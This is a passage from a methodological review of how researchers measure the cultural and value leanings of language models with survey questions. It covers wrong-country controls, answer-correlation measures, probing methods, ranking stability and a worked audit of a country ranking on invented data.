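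Researchers also disagree about whether changing the prompt's language reduces the Western lean. Liu and colleagues found that a Chinese prompt raised the average similarity to China from 0.812 to 0.837, about as much as an English instruction to answer as a Chinese person did. Using both raised it to 0.859. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, naming the country in an English prompt worked better than changing the language, and combining the two brought no further improvement.

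The measures may account for some of this. A similarity score rises when a model's percentages move closer to those of one country. In its comparison of prompts, *LLMs and Cultural Values* also examined whether differences between the model's answers for 11 countries followed the real differences. Changing the prompt language can raise the similarity score without making the differences between countries more accurate.

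*LLMs and Cultural Values* reports a free-text study in which Kharchenko and colleagues (2024) asked five models for advice on situations that reflected Hofstede's cultural dimensions. All five favoured long-term orientation, a value associated most with East Asia and much less with the United States. This result runs against a Western lean, so a single position on a scale from Western to non-Western would not describe these models well.

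The table lists the studies in the order in which they first appear here.

| Study | Models | Questions | Answer format | Result | Option order varied? | Uniform respondent included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | 5 GPT models | 10 from the World Values Survey | Written reply | Closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries | None mentioned in the later summary | None mentioned in the later summary |
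| Ryan, Held and Yang | 9 open models | 245 from Pew and the World Values Survey | Option probabilities | Tuning moved models towards the United States relative to Nigeria, Jordan and China | Not in the main analysis | Not in the main analysis |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 | 144 from the World Values Survey | Written percentages | High scores with the United States, Canada and Chile, but also Mongolia and Slovakia | Yes, as a check | No, but a global-average respondent |
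| *LLMs and Cultural Values* | 10 | 63, of which 23 in the country correlations | Written numbers | Closest to Germany, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan | Not among the prompt variants | No, but even answers earn no correlation |
| Jeripity Venkata | 3 | 10 dilemmas | Free-text advice, rated by two models | More individualist than the survey benchmark in 9 of 10 countries | No options to reorder | Not applicable |

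## 2025 and 2026: study designs that separate a cultural lean from an answer artifact

Most of the recent country comparisons lacked a uniform respondent, but other researchers have used different checks. They deliberately name the wrong country, examine how answers to different questions go together, score one model in three ways, or test whether a ranking of models holds when the setting changes.

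### Naming the wrong country

If a model's predictions for Japan reflect what people there think, they should get worse when the prompt names Peru instead. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this as a control in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. They asked seven open models how someone from a given country would answer World Values Survey questions, and read the predictions from the probabilities of the option letters. In the control runs, they named a random country in the prompt but still scored the predictions against the original country's answers.

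They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) to bring its letter probabilities closer to the national shares. The training covered 46 countries and 150 questions. Every test set left out those countries, those questions or both. The table shows each model's average Jensen-Shannon similarity over five test sets.

| Model | Before, random country | Before, right country | After, random country | After, right country |
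|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 0.748 | 0.749 | 0.789 | 0.808 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.751 | 0.754 | 0.787 | 0.819 |
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 0.764 | 0.765 | 0.787 | 0.812 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.599 | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 |
| Distil-Qwen 7B | 0.650 | 0.648 | 0.786 | 0.801 |
| Distil-Qwen 14B | 0.712 | 0.721 | 0.795 | 0.826 |
| Distil-Qwen 32B | 0.691 | 0.701 | 0.796 | 0.822 |

Before fine-tuning, naming the right country raised the score by only 0.005 on average. Vicuna 7B scored 0.749 with the right country and 0.748 with a random one, so it could reach a fair score without knowing anything about the country.

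After fine-tuning, the right country was worth 0.026 on average. But scores with a random country rose too, and for six of the seven models that rise was more than half as large as the full improvement. Llama 3 8B Instruct gained 0.210 with the right country and 0.187 with a random one, so it had mostly learned what people in many countries tend to answer. (Cao and colleagues write of average drops of 16.7% after fine-tuning and 3.7% before it when a random country replaces the right one. Their own table implies about 3% and under 1%.)

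The researchers also shuffled the options for the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct and concluded that order was not a major concern. Its average score fell from 0.823 to 0.782, a loss of 0.041, which is slightly more than the 0.037 it lost when the prompt named a random country. The loss from shuffling was about three times as large on questions from the training set as on new ones, so the model may have partly learned which letter was popular on each question.

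Swapping in a random country cannot by itself reveal a Western lean. A model that gave American answers whatever country the prompt named would show no gap between the right country and a random one, and the same is true of one that spread its answers evenly across the options. A researcher would have to score each prediction against every country to tell the two apart. The gap also shrinks when the random country is similar to the right one. The largest expected gap, which perfect predictions would produce, is one minus the average similarity between two randomly paired countries.

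### Whether the answers hang together

People's opinions are linked across questions. For example, those who want religion to play a stronger role in society may also be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. A model could match the average answer to each question without reproducing this link.

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, proposes a measure of this difference, the *self-correlation distance*. For a country, the researcher calculates the correlation between the answers to every pair of questions across respondents. For a model, the researcher runs the whole questionnaire many times, with some randomness, and treats each conversation as one respondent. If rᵢⱼ is the correlation between questions i and j, the distance is:

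D(model, country) = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ (rᵢⱼ(model) − rᵢⱼ(country))² )

Suppose the correlations among three questions are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in a country and 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 in a model. The differences are 0.5, 0.4 and 0. Each pair of questions appears twice in the sum of squared differences, so the distance is √(2 × (0.25 + 0.16)) ≈ 0.91.

Libovický put 143 World Values Survey questions to four instruction-tuned models in English, German and Czech. The models gave either a number alone or their reasons followed by a number. The table shows the English results against the United States, with three national publics for comparison. The mean squared difference compares average answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The strength column summarises how large the correlations are overall, and for Americans it is 1.66. (The published values are too small for the raw formula with 143 questions, so they must be on some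 other scale, but they remain comparable with one another.)

| Respondent | Mean squared difference from the US | Strength of correlations | Self-correlation distance from the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, number only | 0.073 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3 8B, with reasons | 0.059 | 1.70 | 1.29 |
| Mistral 7B, number only | 0.041 | 1.77 | 1.17 |
| Mistral 7B, with reasons | 0.022 | 2.80 | 1.62 |
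| EuroLLM 9B, number only | 0.059 | 2.55 | 1.56 |
| EuroLLM 9B, with reasons | 0.125 | 2.97 | 1.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, number only | 0.074 | 3.33 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, with reasons | 0.062 | 1.52 | 1.25 |
| British public | 0.009 | 1.54 | 0.79 |
| German public | 0.016 | 1.11 | 0.78 |
| Iranian public | 0.046 | 1.06 | 0.95 |

When Mistral gave its reasons, its average answers were about as close to Americans' as some Western publics' are to one another. But its answers were connected to one another very differently from Americans', and far more rigidly. By this second measure, even Iranians are much more like Americans than Mistral is. The close match in average answers also depended on sampling many replies. When the model gave a single reply by always choosing the most likely next token, the mean squared difference was 0.188 instead of 0.022.

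Libovický writes that the models were consistently further from people than the publics were from one another, which is true for the United States but not for every country. When Llama 3 answered in German and gave its reasons, it was 0.89 from the Chinese public, closer than the American public at 0.92.

The new measure also needs a baseline, because a respondent whose answers to different questions were unrelated would come closest to the publics with the weakest correlations, which are Iran, Germany and China. Llama 3's answers were weakly correlated when it gave only numbers, and its distance was 0.93 to 0.96 from those three publics but 1.17 to 1.26 from the United States, Britain and Czechia. That ranking is therefore little evidence of shared values.

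Strong correlations can also come from a habit of choosing high or low numbers. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Meyer and colleagues (2026) that compared 56 instruction-tuned models with people on 29 psychological questionnaires. Some of the statements in these questionnaires point in opposite directions. People who scored high on one kind of statement tended to score low on the other, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82, but in the models the correlations were positive, between +0.61 and +0.81. The same habit could have linked answers in Libovický's test, where each run was a single conversation. Reversing the scales in half of the runs would help show how much the habit contributed.

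The distance also cannot be calculated for a model that always gives the same answers, because a correlation requires variation. This seriously limits its use for newer chat models with highly concentrated answers.

### Three ways to score one model

In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) held the model and the question fixed and changed how they read the answer. They used 206 World Values Survey questions and ten instruction-tuned models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Qwen 2.5 72B. They read answers in three ways, using the probabilities of the option letters, the likelihood of each full answer (such as "A. Very important"), and the counts from ten written replies.

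For each method they varied the prompt, reversed which letter went with which option, and replaced the letters with numbers. They then measured how often the top answer changed and how far the whole distribution moved. These changes affected the results of all three methods, though less so in larger models. Scoring the full answer was the most stable method overall. When the letters or order changed, written replies were more stable than letter probabilities in the Llama and Qwen models, but not in every model.

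Some of the full-answer method's stability may come from its arithmetic. The method takes the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities, then rescales these means to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "A" 90% and "B" 10%, and after either letter is certain to copy that option's three remaining tokens. The geometric means are 0.9^(1/4) = 0.974 and 0.1^(1/4) = 0.562, which rescale to 63% and 37%.

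If the model keeps favouring "A" when the letters are swapped, its answer reverses under both methods. The Jensen-Shannon distance between the two versions is 0.73 for letter probabilities but 0.23 for full answers. The full-answer method looks steadier because it flattens the distribution, which would also bring the model's answers closer to those of divided publics. Shen and colleagues note that a method that always gave every option the same probability would be perfectly robust but meaningless. The flattening does not explain why the top answer also changed less often in some models.

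Their treatment of written replies has a similar side effect. They count a reply with no valid option as an equal fraction of a vote for each option, so if a model refused half the time, half of its votes would be spread evenly across the options.

To see whether the answers carried any information, the researchers named one of six countries in the prompt. Similarity to that country nearly always increased, and for most models the gain was largest under letter probabilities. The written replies of some models, including Llama 3.1 70B, changed little. But the test compares naming a country with naming none, and it lacks a wrong-country control like that of Cao and colleagues, so some of the gain could come from asking the model to answer as a person at all.

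Shen and colleagues also compared the models' stated values with their ratings of actions. In one scenario, a spouse suggests that elderly parents move in, and the two actions reflect different views of how important family is. The correlations were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, and for some smaller models they were negative or not significant. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the scenarios, which may explain some of the mismatch. Even so, a model whose survey answers resemble a country's may not favour actions consistent with those answers.

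### A stable order among models

*GYROval*, the test by Didenko and colleagues, has 224 short scenarios in which the model chooses between two acceptable courses of action that represent opposite values. On one axis the choice is between obedience and personal freedom (the "emancipative" side), and on the other it is between sacred and secular values. A model's score is the share of its choices on the emancipative or secular side.

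The scenarios cover seven themes and four roles: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf, and judging another person's behaviour. The twenty models' average score was 0.573 when acting as agents and 0.797 when judging others, a difference of more than 20% of the scale. The average was 0.549 for scenarios about science and 0.756 for scenarios about family.

The researchers then asked whether the order of the models stayed the same. They used *Kendall's W*, which measures agreement between several rankings. For m rankings of n models without ties, the researcher adds up each model's ranks and takes S, the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean:

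W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 in one role and 1, 3, 2, 4 in another, their totals are 2, 5, 5 and 8. S is 18, and W is 216/240 = 0.90. W is 1 for identical rankings and averages 1/m for random ones.

| What changed | Rankings compared | Expected by chance | W, obedient to emancipative | W, sacred to secular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Theme | 7 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
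| Language (English or Russian) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Sampling temperature | 2 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The language and temperature tests covered eleven of the models. Agreement was above chance in every case, but the ranking was most stable at the extremes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role on both axes, while gpt-oss-120b ranged from 4th to 18th on the sacred-secular axis. A W of 0.51 across four roles corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.35 between two roles.

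#### Why this does not place a model near a country

Even a perfectly stable order would not show which country a model resembles. Suppose three models score 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 as advisers, and 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 as agents. The order is the same in both roles, so W is 1. If two countries could be placed on the same scale at 0.45 and 0.75, the middle model would be closer to the second country as an adviser and to the first as an agent.

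No people answered these scenarios, so the countries' true positions are unknown. Didenko and colleagues decline to put the models on a map of countries because the models' scores are shares of choices, while the countries' coordinates come from a statistical analysis of survey answers.

An artifact could also produce a stable ranking of the models, because the answer options always appeared in the same sequence. A word-based check could identify the emancipative or secular option in 141 items, and that option came second in 129 of them (91.5%). If all the items follow this pattern, a model with no opinions would score 0.83 if it picked the second option 90% of the time and 0.55 if it picked it 56% of the time. The twenty models' actual scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.84.

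Such a preference would persist across every theme and language and keep a model's rank steady. It would not by itself explain why scores changed so much with the role, so the content clearly mattered too. The researchers mention a pilot that found no substantial order effect, but they have no record of the pilot's size or the models it used. They plan a new run with both orders.

### A worked audit of a country ranking

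Several of these checks can be combined. Suppose a researcher puts eight two-option questions to a chat model and compares it with three invented countries, Northland, Eastland and Southland. The researcher asks each question in the four versions used earlier for the trust item. On question 1, the model gives the same option these shares:

| Version | Letter and line of the option | Model's share |
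|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | A, first line | 90% |
| 2 | B, second line | 25% |
| 3 | B, first line | 50% |
| 4 | A, second line | 75% |

The option averages 82.5% when labeled "A" and 37.5% when labeled "B", a label effect of 45 points. It averages 70% when listed first and 50% when listed second, an order effect of 20 points. The order-averaged answer is 60%. Averaging the log-odds instead would give 63%, so averaging the percentages obscures little of the model's preference on this question.

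The next table gives the share for the option that came first in the original version of each question, in per cent.

| Question | Model, original | Model, averaged | Northland | Eastland | Southland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 90 | 60 | 55 | 70 | 30 |
| 3 | 75 | 40 | 45 | 40 | 80 |
| 4 | 85 | 55 | 60 | 80 | 75 |
| 5 | 95 | 65 | 65 | 75 | 25 |
| 6 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 65 | 70 |
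| 7 | 90 | 60 | 55 | 75 | 15 |
| 8 | 75 | 45 | 50 | 70 | 85 |

The score on a question is again one minus the difference between the two shares. Averaged over the eight questions, the scores are:

| Respondent | Northland | Eastland | Southland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, original version | 0.688 | 0.844 | 0.613 |
| Model, averaged | 0.956 | 0.850 | 0.656 |
| Uniform respondent | 0.925 | 0.781 | 0.725 |
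| Averaged model minus uniform respondent | +0.031 | +0.069 | −0.069 |

In the original version, the model seems closest to Eastland, whose people often choose the first option. After averaging, the model is closer to Northland than to Eastland by 0.106. But the uniform respondent is also closest to Northland, by a wider margin of 0.144, because Northlanders are the most evenly divided.

#### Intervals over questions

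The researcher also needs to know whether a lead depends on a few questions, which more runs of the same questions would not show. In *GYROval*, thirty runs of each scenario at temperature 0 gave almost identical choices, so thousands of responses from a model carried about as much information as one response per scenario. Didenko and colleagues found that 11 of 22 differences between English and Russian were significant after correction for multiple tests when they treated every response as separate evidence, but none were when they treated each scenario as one piece of evidence.

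The audit therefore calculates a country's lead on each question separately. On question 1, the averaged model scores 1.00 with Northland and 0.60 with Southland, a lead of 0.40. The uniform respondent scores 0.90 and 0.70, a lead of 0.20. Subtracting the second lead from the first gives 0.20. The 95% interval is the mean of the eight results plus or minus 2.36 × their standard deviation / √8.

| Comparison | Mean lead | 95% interval |
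|---|---|---|
| Eastland over Northland, original version | 0.156 | 0.077 to 0.235 |
| Northland over Eastland, averaged | 0.106 | 0.031 to 0.182 |
| Northland over Eastland, averaged, minus the uniform respondent's lead | −0.038 | −0.081 to 0.006 |
| Northland over Southland, averaged, minus the uniform respondent's lead | 0.100 | 0.011 to 0.189 |

The first two intervals exclude zero although they support opposite rankings. An interval over questions accounts for the choice of questions, but not for a letter preference or the advantage of divided publics. After allowing for the uniform respondent, Northland's lead over Eastland disappears and its lead over Southland shrinks from 0.300 to 0.100. The results therefore support only the claim that the model is closer to Northland than to Southland, by more than evenly spread answers explain. A comparison with the global-average respondent would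 show whether Northland's answers are simply more typical.

Eight questions are too few for a real study. If 200 questions had the same mean and spread, the third interval would narrow to between −0.045 and −0.030, and the corrected comparison would favour Eastland. That calculation treats the questions as independent. If many concerned one subject, such as sexual morality, the researcher should treat related questions as a group, which would usually widen the interval. The intervals also omit sampling error in the national surveys.
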